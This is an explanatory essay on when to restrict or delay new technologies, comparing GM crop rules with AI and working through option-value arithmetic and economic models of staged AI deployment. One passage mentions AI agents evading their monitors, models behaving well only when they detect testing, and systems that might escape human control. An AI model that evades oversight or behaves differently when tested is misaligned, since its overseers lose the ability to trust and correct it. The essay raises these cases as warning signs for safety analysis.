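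Critics did not accept that the question was settled, and *Regulating genetic engineering (2015)* denied that scientists agreed about the safety of GM products. Yet the European Commission's own 2010 review, covering more than 130 research projects, had concluded that GM organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. The EU did not loosen its rules on growing GM crops in response. Instead, in 2015 it let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. One insect-resistant maize, which the EU approved before the moratorium, is still the only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain and Portugal.

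Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fall under the GM rules. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to exempt edited plants that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. The exemption excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides, the trait in the British trials, so those crops will stay under the GM rules. The agreed plan allows two years of preparation once the law is in force, so in late 2026 the GM rules still cover even the plants it would exempt.

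### Why one restriction ended and the other lasted

One reason is that recombinant DNA could be studied safely while its wider use was restricted. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that researchers can revise a precautionary ban only if they can investigate the danger without creating it. For example, aircraft makers tested whether passengers' electronic devices interfered with planes by running the devices in empty planes on the ground. Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria allowed most recombinant DNA research to be done safely, although they also slowed the research. A crop's effects on wildlife appear only in fields, so Britain had to allow some planting to learn about them.

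This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the British trials succeeded and the European restriction outlasted them. People's reasons for objecting mattered more. People mostly feared that recombinant DNA would create a dangerous germ, and evidence could reduce that fear. Many Europeans also disliked GM crops because they distrusted seed companies, wanted a different kind of farming or saw no benefit for shoppers. Evidence that the food was safe answered none of these objections.

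The restricted groups also differed greatly in influence. Molecular biologists had proposed the limits on recombinant DNA, advised NIH on them, and wanted to get back to work. By 1978 they could point to bacteria that made human insulin. The seed companies wanted approvals just as much, but they had to persuade governments whose voters were often hostile.

Finally, NIH could change its guidelines without a vote in Congress. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that Fredrickson preferred guidelines to law partly because they were easier to revise. Congress considered twelve bills to regulate the research and passed none. If one of them had fixed the 1976 containment levels in law, the evidence from Falmouth might have taken far longer to have any effect. European crop approvals, by contrast, depended on votes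 among national governments, and those votes often produced no clear majority for or against a crop.

Restrictions on AI could likewise be loosened or stay in place. Testers can study whether a model can break into a computer network by using an isolated network, and a government could agree in advance which results would end the restriction. Measuring the effects of AI tutors on pupils requires a trial in real schools, for which Britain's split-field crop trials are a good model. But if parents object mainly to companies collecting their children's data, a trial of what pupils learn will not address that objection.

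## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The strongest case for caution is that a mistaken restriction deprives people of a technology's benefits only until someone lifts it, while a mistaken release may do permanent harm. European governments could still allow the GM crops they have kept out for more than 25 years. If they had allowed a crop whose genes then spread into wild plants, they might never have been able to remove those genes. It can therefore make sense to hold back even an AI system that is probably harmless.

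### The arithmetic of waiting

In the 1970s, economists first put a value on keeping such a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that people could develop now or later but could never restore. If people will know more later about what the land is worth, a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits overstates the case for developing it now, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide later. Claude Henry published much the same idea, also in 1974.

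The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose it would bring benefits worth 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that it also does damage worth 4 in each period, for a net loss of 3. Anything in the second period counts for 0.9 of what it would count for now, and nobody can withdraw the system after deployment. The expected value per period is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so full deployment now is worth

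0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38

Now suppose researchers will know by the second period whether the system is harmful, whether or not anyone has used it. A developer who waits gets nothing in the first period and deploys in the second only if the system is harmless:

0 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72

Waiting is worth 0.34 more than deploying, even though deployment has a positive expected value. Waiting gives up an expected 0.2 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 0.54 in the second (0.9 × 0.2 × 3).

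Economists call the 0.54 the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, describes it as the value of learning for someone who has held back, and distinguishes it from the net value of holding back, which here is 0.34. The economist Myrick Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that Freeman had confused it with the net value, and that only the net value can be negative.

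Deploying now can be better than waiting even when the harm would be irreversible, if the risk is small enough. In this example, with a 5% chance of harm, deploying now is worth 1.52 and waiting 0.86, and waiting is better only if the chance of harm is above about 15%.

With only two periods, though, waiting uses up half the system's life. If the system ran forever, with the same 20% chance of harm, deploying now would be worth 2 and waiting one period would be worth 7.2, because a short delay loses little compared with a harm that never ends.

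### When knowledge depends on use

The example assumes that we will learn the truth without deployment. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, call this "a very important assumption" and defend it with a wild relative of maize from the mountains of Mexico, which might help breeders develop perennial maize. Botanists found the plant by searching for it, and they learn its value by studying it. Developing the land would have destroyed it. In the paper's partly hypothetical figures, the land's expected future value is $3.1 billion if developed and less than $0.8 billion if preserved, yet the option value of preserving it for now is about $330 million.

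Fisher (1997) adds in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker is assumed to learn by waiting. If a developer can find out whether the AI system is harmful only through its use, one who waits reaches the second period knowing no more than before. Deploying in the second period then has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, less than half the 0.38 from deploying at once.

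Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, dropped the assumption that learning does not depend on development. Freeman did so independently the same year. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, illustrates their point with oil under a wilderness, where a company has to develop some of the land to find out how much oil is there. Irreversibility does not always favour delay when use produces the knowledge.

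Many AI risks fall between the maize and oil cases, because laboratory work may or may not settle the question. In the example, waiting is better than full deployment if research without deployment has more than a 37% chance of finding the truth in time. That condition seems likely to hold for research on a model's ability to write attack code, and much less likely for research on its effect on lonely teenagers.

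Even if people can learn about the risks only by using the system, the example doesn't favour a full release. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal the truth. On that assumption, a tiny trial of the AI system would be worth almost 0.72, because it would expose hardly anyone. A trial on a tenth of users would be worth 0.69, compared with 0.38 for full deployment. Fisher and Hanemann therefore ask how much development the information requires. For a harm that strikes 1 user in 50,000, the answer was about 150,000 people, a tiny share of a popular chatbot's users. A small trial would not reveal harms that appear only when everyone uses a system at once.

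Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, found that adding the chance to learn from development can lead a decision-maker to preserve more land, because someone who would otherwise have developed everything now has a reason to try a small part first. Critics who say that people learn about AI by using it are right about many harms, but this supports a limited release with good monitoring at least as well as it supports a release to everyone.

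People who expect to know more later may take more risk now, because they also expect to be better at correcting their mistakes. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only under restrictive but plausible conditions.

### What people cannot undo

Few decisions about AI are as final as the one in the example. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the effects would fade if people stopped causing them and how much people could undo them by trying. In the example, deploying at once would be better than waiting if the chance of withdrawing a harmful system after the first period were above 63%. For a system that would otherwise run forever, that chance would have to be above 96%.

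Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the form of deployment closest to irreversible. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. No company or court can delete every copy. The model does matter less over time, as better ones replace it and fewer people run it. That is some reassurance about spam, which people would write with a newer model anyway, but much less about weapons, because instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous however old the model is.

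A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but by then people may depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many attached users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. OpenAI was able to reverse its decision to deploy GPT-4o, but it didn't retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026, six months later than planned.

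Institutions may find it harder to reverse course. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. In their economic model, each industry has some probability of being unable to switch back, which is a sensible way to treat dependence. But schools can reverse some habits. France banned mobile phones in its primary and lower secondary schools in 2018, long after most teenagers had them.

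Some harm is permanent even when the decision that caused it is easy to reverse. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering update in about a day, but this did not help anyone the update had already hurt. Withdrawing a dangerous system quickly cannot undo any deaths it has already caused, but it does limit their number, which depends on how many people use the system before someone notices the danger and stops it.

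Competition can also make a release hard to reverse. Once one company sells a new kind of system, its rivals hurry to match it, and withdrawing the original product no longer restores the earlier situation. Competition also reduces the value of waiting, because a company that holds back keeps society's choice open only if its rivals hold back too. How much it reduces that value depends on how far ahead the leader is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the leader could pause for about a year before its rival caught up. An agreement between the two could extend that period.

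### Restrictions can be hard to undo too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that option value can justify precaution, but points out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that precaution often causes irreversible losses too. Nobody can recover the money and effort spent on a needless precaution. Strictly speaking, every loss is irreversible because time runs only one way, so a useful principle has to be limited to losses that are large and hard to repair.

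OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes the same problem in climate policy. Cutting emissions commits resources that cannot be recovered, while postponing the cuts allows more warming. With AI, patients can die because regulators hold back a useful medical system or because they allow a faulty one, and both harms are irreversible. Choosing between those risks therefore requires an estimate of how many deaths each error would cause.

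The example counts the benefits people forgo while waiting, an expected 0.2 in the first period. But it assumes that the developer is allowed to deploy as soon as researchers find the system harmless. If the restriction might stay in force even after that finding, waiting is worth less than 0.72, and deploying now becomes the better choice once the chance of this exceeds 47%. Europe's long resistance to GM crops shows that this is plausible.

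Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, concludes that a government should start with a milder policy than it would otherwise choose if it may be unable to loosen the policy later, and a stricter one if it may be unable to tighten it. If it may be unable to do either, the best starting policy could be milder or stricter. A limit on access to a hosted chatbot is closer to the first case, because a company can still withdraw the chatbot if the limit proves too loose, whereas there is no way to tighten the rule once a model's weights are published.

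### Harms that leave no second try

Sunstein's comparison becomes harder when one of the two errors would destroy humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and dangerous machines by surviving their mistakes. For existential risks, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before anything had gone wrong.

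Bostrom's first man-made example is the atomic bomb test of 1945. Some physicists had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which they could not safely test. They calculated that such a reaction would lose energy too quickly to keep going. People can thus learn something about this kind of harm without a trial, but the physicists relied on a good theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has an equally good theory of how an advanced AI system will behave.

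Opponents of regulation object that there are no statistics on AI catastrophes. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) replies that people can sometimes see a first disaster coming, and gives the example of geologists who expected Mount St. Helens to erupt after more than a century of quiet. Geologists had studied deposits from the volcano's earlier eruptions, which weakens the example, but the paper is right that a lack of statistics does not make a danger small.

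Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, applies Bostrom's argument to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Developers can experiment freely with systems too weak to overpower humanity, but at some point they will run one that is strong enough, and their methods must work on that "first critical try". Yudkowsky thinks people could probably solve the problem if they had unlimited attempts, as they have in other sciences. He considers it deadly because the systems that are safe to experiment on differ in kind from the one that could overpower humanity.

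### Whether small failures warn of large ones

If AI progresses gradually, as OpenAI described in 2025, the opposite view follows, because weaker systems would show milder forms of each danger while people could still correct them. Yudkowsky's critical try would then come after many closely similar ones.

Events in 2026 partly support OpenAI's view. The hack of Hugging Face and similar incidents were small versions of the failures people fear. They came well before any system could have taken control from people, and they led developers to slow or pause some training.

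Experience in other industries is less reassuring. In 1931 the insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. BP's record on personal injuries at its American refineries was improving when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken that record for evidence that its processes were safe. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so BP could learn little about the danger of an explosion from having fewer of them.

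People can misread a warning even when it comes from the same fault that later causes a disaster. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights before a seal failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986. Because those earlier flights had returned safely, managers concluded that the damage was tolerable. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the accident, wrote, "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred."

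An agent that evades its monitor in a coding task is a useful warning about loss of control, while a chatbot that invents a legal case is not. The absence of warnings is harder to interpret. A model too weak to escape human control gains nothing by trying, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a model that could escape would behave. A model may also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

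A record without catastrophes also covers few generations of models. If ten generations pass without one, the true risk could still be as high as 26% per generation, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three. The record can also never include an extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Weaker systems can therefore provide good evidence that something is wrong, but only weak evidence that a much stronger system will be safe.

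### How long a delay is worth

Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people need not wait until they are certain before building superintelligence, even if a mistake would be final. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could halt ageing, so that people died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. On these figures, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

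That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it does not show that anyone should hurry. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. About 0.75% of people die each year, and those who died during a year's delay would miss the benefits. If all that counts is a person's chance of living to enjoy them, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to less than about 19.4%. A year of successful safety research might well do that, but if nobody learned anything in that time, the only effect would be that more people died before the benefits arrived.

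Bostrom's models add factors such as quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits. Under many assumptions, the best policy in these models is to move quickly to a system capable of superintelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause is most useful at that point because researchers can learn from studying and testing the actual system, without waiting for the public to use it. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

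The result depends heavily on whose interests are counted. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore reach very different conclusions about how long to wait.

Waiting also carries some danger if the model stays in use. Gan separates the danger of running a model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. A pause prevents the danger from new advances, but the danger from running the current model keeps building up. Slower progress spreads the same advances over more months, so it reduces the total danger only if safety research improves in the meantime.

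In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than a proposed monthly limit allows. A company that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months and get below the limit in about 17 months. It would have 30 months in total, including the time to develop the model, before a rival overtook it. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if it were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep the danger below the limit without letting the rival overtake.

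## Economic models of how fast to deploy while learning

How long it is worth delaying deployment depends on how quickly knowledge accumulates, and on whether it accumulates faster when more people use the system. Since 2023, economists have built several models of this problem for AI. The best policy is decades of caution in some models and deploying sooner in order to learn in others, mostly because their assumptions differ about where knowledge comes from.

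### A disaster that time reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The more capable the technology has become by then, the greater the damage.

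At first nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year is mildly reassuring. Let μ be the probability that there will be a disaster, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would strike. The probability then changes over time according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20% and the disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive (λ = 0.05), μ falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. The equation does not include the number of people using the technology, so learning proceeds at the same pace whether every school uses it or none does.

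A sector should switch when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster at that moment. The expected loss is the probability of a disaster then, times the probability that the sector cannot switch back, times the discounted cost of being stuck. Sectors that would lose little in a disaster therefore switch first.

Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20% in their numerical example. They chose twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts so as to cover lesser harms too. They assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

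A better technology should take longer to spread, but only where the damage it could do exceeds what it produces. One reason is that its potential damage grows with its abilities. Another is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses a small part of them, while a disaster could destroy much more. In sectors with smaller potential damage, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

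Using the slower growth rate in the adoption rule shows how much the result depends on the assumption about learning. Under the rule, no sector should use the technology for about the first 18 years, and half should be using it only after 35. In those first 18 years, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to 9%, although nobody is using the technology. If its harms could be discovered only through use, people would learn nothing during that time.

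Acemoglu and Lensman write that they made the assumption for simplicity, and they consider it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. That is true of a model's ability to write attack code, but it is less convincing for their own example of language models in schools, since somebody has to try the models with pupils to find out whether they harm learning. Acemoglu and Lensman leave experimentation, such as adoption in a few sectors first, to future work.

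The timetable also depends heavily on the expected time until a disaster, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 20 years for illustration. If it were two years, the same rule would lead to full adoption in about 12 or 13 years at either growth rate. The model therefore gives a good reason for gradual adoption when harm is hard to reverse, but its 40 to 60 years should not be read as a forecast or a recommended schedule.

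Private companies would adopt faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt in the wrong order, since a use that greatly harms society may do the company little harm. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would need to know in detail how much damage each sector could cause. Acemoglu and Lensman's simpler alternative is to let low-damage sectors adopt freely and bar the others from adopting until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is a temporary ban on some uses rather than a supervised trial.

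### When only use reveals the harm

A July 2023 reply to Acemoglu and Lensman on the economics blog Marginal Revolution pointed out that early adoption, especially if selective, may help people learn. Gans built a model around that idea. In the first of two periods, a share x of potential users gets the system. If the system is harmful, the chance of discovering this is also x. If no harm comes to light, the probability that the system is harmful falls from μ to

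μ′ = μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

The numerator is the probability that the system is harmful and nobody has noticed. The denominator adds the probability that the system is safe. If μ starts at 20%, releasing the system to half the users and seeing no sign of harm lowers μ to 11%. Releasing the system to everyone reveals whether it is harmful.

This can be applied to the AI system from the calculation of the value of waiting. It brings a benefit of 1 in each period, has a 20% chance of also doing damage worth 4, and its second period counts for 0.9 of the first. If the developer can withdraw the system, full deployment is worth an expected 0.2 in the first period. In the second, the system stays in use only if it is safe:

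0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.92

A developer who deploys nothing in the first period learns nothing, so releasing the system in the second period is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The comparison changes if people who have the system in the first period must keep it in the second.

| Share of users in the first period | Value if reversible | Value if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.92 | 0.38 |
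| 68.5% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Nobody | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For irreversible deployment, the value of starting with a share x is

V(x) = (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the discount factor of 0.9. The first term is what deployment would be worth if nobody learned anything. The second is the value of learning. There is a probability μx that the system is harmful and people discover it, and the discovery protects the share 1 − x who do not have the system yet. If nobody has the system, there is no discovery, and if everybody has it, there is nobody left to protect. The best share lies in between:

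x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]

This gives 68.5% in the example. Full deployment is best only if the chance of harm is below about 15%.

A developer who thinks the system is more likely to be harmful may still want to deploy it in order to learn. Suppose the chance of harm is 35%, so that deployment loses an expected 0.4 in the first period. If it is reversible, full deployment is still worth −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.185, which is better than the zero from never deploying. In general, reversible deployment is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below

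(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

or about 39% in the example. If deployment is irreversible, the limit is about 29%, so at 35% it is better to deploy nothing. (These formulas follow from Gans's assumptions. The January 2024 manuscript prints different ones, which do not match its own payoffs and would put the limit for reversible deployment at 61%.)

A good laboratory test can be much better than either kind of deployment. At a 35% chance of harm, a perfect test without any users would be worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, because it provides the same knowledge without the expected loss of 0.4. Even a test with a 58% chance of detecting an existing harm would be worth as much as full reversible deployment. Critics of restriction therefore can't rely only on the fact that tests are imperfect.

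Gans compares the case for early deployment under each kind of learning with the case for it if learning were impossible. Here "optimistic" means deployment has a positive expected value before anyone learns more, which in the example requires a chance of harm below 25%.

| Source of knowledge | Reversible deployment | Irreversible deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
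| Laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

"Faster" means that learning adds to the value of early deployment, but the added value does not always change the decision. An optimistic developer with a reversible system would release it to everyone even if there were nothing to learn from doing so. In the example, learning from reversible use changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between 25% and 39%. For irreversible use, a pessimist should deploy to learn only when that chance is between 25% and 29%.

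In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Gans still concluded that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption is reversible. This is a fair summary of the direction of the effect, but how often the effect is large enough to matter depends on the parameter values.

### How much a small trial can teach

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of users in the trial, which makes small trials look poor. If deployment is irreversible and the chance of harm is 20%, starting with a tenth of users is worth only 0.25. The same trial would be worth 0.69 if any trial revealed the truth, and 0.44 if a trial of that size had a 50% chance of revealing the harm. Even 0.44 is slightly more than the best policy is worth in Gans's model.

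For many harms, a small trial reveals far more than its share of users suggests. A trial of 150,000 people has a 95% chance of detecting a harm that affects 1 user in 50,000. On a service with a hundred million users, that trial would include only 0.15% of users, so Gans's formula would put the chance of discovery at 0.15%. The formula is more plausible for harms that appear only when most people use a system at once.

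Gans's advice is more cautious than his model. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments with AI while people can still limit the damage, and for ways to make adoption easier to reverse. But in the model, a small reversible trial can be useless to a pessimist. For someone who puts the chance of harm at 35%, a trial that produces no bad news justifies wider deployment only if it covers at least 38% of users. The advice makes more sense if small trials reveal more than they do in the model.

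Gans also considers spending on defences that would limit the damage if the system proved harmful. Such spending makes learning from use less valuable. In the example, cutting the damage from 4 to 2 would reduce the value of what people learn from full reversible deployment from 0.54 to 0.18. Gans wants governments to fund several different AI designs, because a regulator who discovers that one design is harmful can do little if nobody has developed a safer one.

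### Developers who expect less harm than regulators

Acemoglu and Lensman, and separately Gans, assume that everyone agrees on how likely harm is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption. In their model, a single developer decides how many people may use an algorithm in the first period. Part of the harm falls on people who do not use it, and the developer expects that harm to be smaller than society does.

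The chance that a trial with n users produces useful information is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed to be sure of getting it and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with a quarter of the necessary users has a 50% chance of success. Each additional user therefore adds less information than the one before. The best trial has

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

users, up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population, and Λ is the expected future gain from knowing the truth divided by the immediate expected loss from letting people use the algorithm.

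In the running example with a 35% chance of harm and reversible deployment, Λ is 0.585/0.4, or about 1.46. If α is 0.5 and a trial on a tenth of the population is certain to reveal the truth, that trial is the best policy. It is worth 0.545, compared with 0.185 for full deployment and zero for no deployment. Even if only full deployment were certain to reveal the truth, the best trial would include 53% of people, because the last users would add little information but face the same risk as everyone else.

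Economists usually propose taxing harm to others at an amount equal to the damage. If the developer pays after the harm occurs, the tax works only when the developer and society have the same expectations. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of harm at 35% and the developer puts it at 10%. The regulator expects a tax bill of 1.4 per period, but the developer expects 0.4. Sales bring a benefit of 1, so the developer expects a profit and releases the system to everyone, while society expects a loss.

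The regulator could instead charge the expected damage of 1.4 in advance. The developer then loses 0.4 per period on the first release, just as society does, but it still thinks there is a 90% chance that a trial will show the system is safe, while the regulator thinks the chance is 65%. If only full deployment is certain to reveal the truth, the developer will want to include everyone in the trial, while the regulator will want to include only 53% of people.

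A larger tax could correct this, but the right amount depends on what the developer believes. The regulator cannot observe these beliefs, and the developer can pay less by pretending to be more worried. A single tax rate for all developers would make some trials too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a cap on the number of users avoids the problem. The regulator sets the cap at the trial size that is best for society, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal depending on the results. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so they all use the full allowance, and the regulator does not need to know their beliefs. The cap also works when developers could not afford to pay for the damage, and when users underestimate how much a system harms them. A tax could do as well only if it worked like a cap, for example by confiscating all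 the revenue of a developer who chose the wrong number of users.

This is a strong argument against relying on liability alone, but it depends on the developer being more optimistic than the regulator. If the developer were more worried, its trial might be too small, and a cap could not make it larger. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge the outcome by society's beliefs, which may be wrong. In the example, requiring a trial on a tenth of users gains 0.36 compared with full deployment if the regulator's estimate of 35% is right, but loses 0.54 if the developer's estimate of 10% is right, because most people go without a useful system in the first period.

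Guerreiro and colleagues present Anthropic's Project Glasswing as the kind of limited release their economic model predicts. A company can learn a good deal about cyberattack and defence by releasing an AI model to hand-picked partners who secure software, but such a release is a poor test of how the general public would use it.

If deployment is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend simply allowing or forbidding it, because they give the second period no weight, which removes any reason to learn. Gans's irreversible case keeps the second period, and a partial release can still protect people who have not yet received the system.

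### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

Developers may also have better information than regulators. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), a developer learns privately while scaling up a technology and has little reason to report what it finds. The regulator also does not know how the developer learns, or how fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee, meaning the one that leaves society best off if the developer learns in the least favourable way.

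They identify weak optimism as the danger. In the running example, society would stop once the chance of harm exceeded 25%, but a developer with the same information who bears only half the damage would continue until it reached 50%. A steady tax on development does not reliably prevent this. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing for a while, and then the absence of bad news makes it just optimistic enough to continue, so society's losses can grow without limit.

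Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a hard quota gives the best guarantee. Up to the quota, the developer pays no extra tax for going further, so bad news can still lead it to stop. Once it reaches the quota, it must stop whatever it believes. This result assumes that the regulator's beliefs stay fixed, which may be roughly true over a short period. If the regulator learns too, the quota should change with what it learns.

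### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's later model, *Technology Speed Limits*, combines learning from use with learning by waiting, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect that takes two years to appear may change how researchers interpret an earlier trial. They assume that scaling up is irreversible, so a developer can stop expanding but cannot reduce the number of users.

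The regulator first works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge. It might allow 150,000 users at first and a million three months later if no worrying reports arrive, and stop further growth if they do. It then turns this plan into a cap, which the developer may stay below without a tax or penalty. The cap is a speed limit on how much the technology can grow from one period to the next.

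The argument that this gives the best worst-case guarantee has two steps. First, the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy can then do better than the regulator's own plan, so no policy can guarantee more than that plan is worth.

The second step shows that the cap always does at least that well. If the developer expands right up to the cap, society gets the regulator's plan. If the developer stays below the cap, it must have found that holding back is worth more to it than expanding. Society suffers relatively more than the developer from a harmful technology, or gains relatively less from a good one, so information that persuades the developer to hold back gives society at least as good a reason to want the same.

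Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the number of possible scales is finite, this is the only policy that both has that guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. This matters because a developer who expects the regulator to change the policy will plan accordingly. A tax that looks sensible at the start may no longer suit the regulator once the technology is widely used.

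A worst-case guarantee protects a regulator who does not know how a developer learns, but it may not give the best result on average. A regulator who knew exactly how the developer learned might do better with another policy. The assumption that deployment is irreversible fits published model weights better than a hosted chatbot. When a company can easily withdraw a system, as in Gans's reversible case, there is less reason to expand slowly.

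When the model includes defences that improve with time, such as safety research, slower expansion gives people time to reduce the harm as well as to learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo still think the 2023 pause letter now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up taught people a great deal. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

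Gan proposes a policy that can keep both danger and delay within limits if safety research is productive enough. A company would put all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follow its original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, capability research would then need only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety.

If safety research is 69% as productive as the scenario assumes, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. Like Gan's other figures, these rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements. If safety research achieves nothing, rules that slow development by limiting computing power for capability research raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay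 in use longer.

### What the models leave out

In Gans's model, regulators see any harm that use reveals, but real companies can hide it, as DuPont did with its findings on PFOA. In the running example with a 35% chance of harm, full reversible deployment was worth 0.185. If there is more than about a 20% chance that evidence of harm never reaches the regulator, that deployment is worse than no deployment. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for private knowledge, but their cap can respond only to what the regulator finds out, so concealment may let the cap rise when it should not.

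A harm can also go unnoticed without anyone hiding it. Acemoglu and Lensman treat a year with no observed disaster as evidence of safety, which is reasonable only if people would recognise a disaster. If half of possible disasters would go unnoticed, 20 such years would lower their estimate from 20% to about 15%, rather than to 8%. A regulator who took the sepsis model's three years in hospitals without a recognised problem as evidence of safety would have been wrong.

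All these models assume that people gradually learn about a single technology, but AI developers keep replacing their systems. Suppose developers replaced the system in the example after the first period with one whose safety was unrelated to the old one's. Full reversible deployment would then be worth 0.38 instead of 0.92, because nothing people had learned would help them decide about the new system.

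Rival countries complicate the comparison with zero deployment. The Marginal Revolution reply raised this objection in 2023, and none of the models treats a rival country as a decision-maker. Gan includes a rival only as a fixed limit on delay. If a country bans a system but still suffers half the damage because others use it, deploying at home adds only the other half. In the example with a 35% chance of harm, deployment would then bring an expected gain of 0.3 per period instead of an expected loss of 0.4. A ban could leave a country exposed in this way to cyberattacks, which cross borders easily. This is much less likely for emotional dependence on a chatbot, where most of the harm falls on people in the country that allows it.

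Finally, the models assume that regulators revise their beliefs correctly and act on them at once. A delay like the one in revising the American rules on recombinant DNA can eliminate most of a trial's value. The trial on a tenth of users was worth 0.545 because everyone could have the system once it proved safe. If the regulator kept the cap at a tenth after a clean result, the trial would be worth about 0.02.

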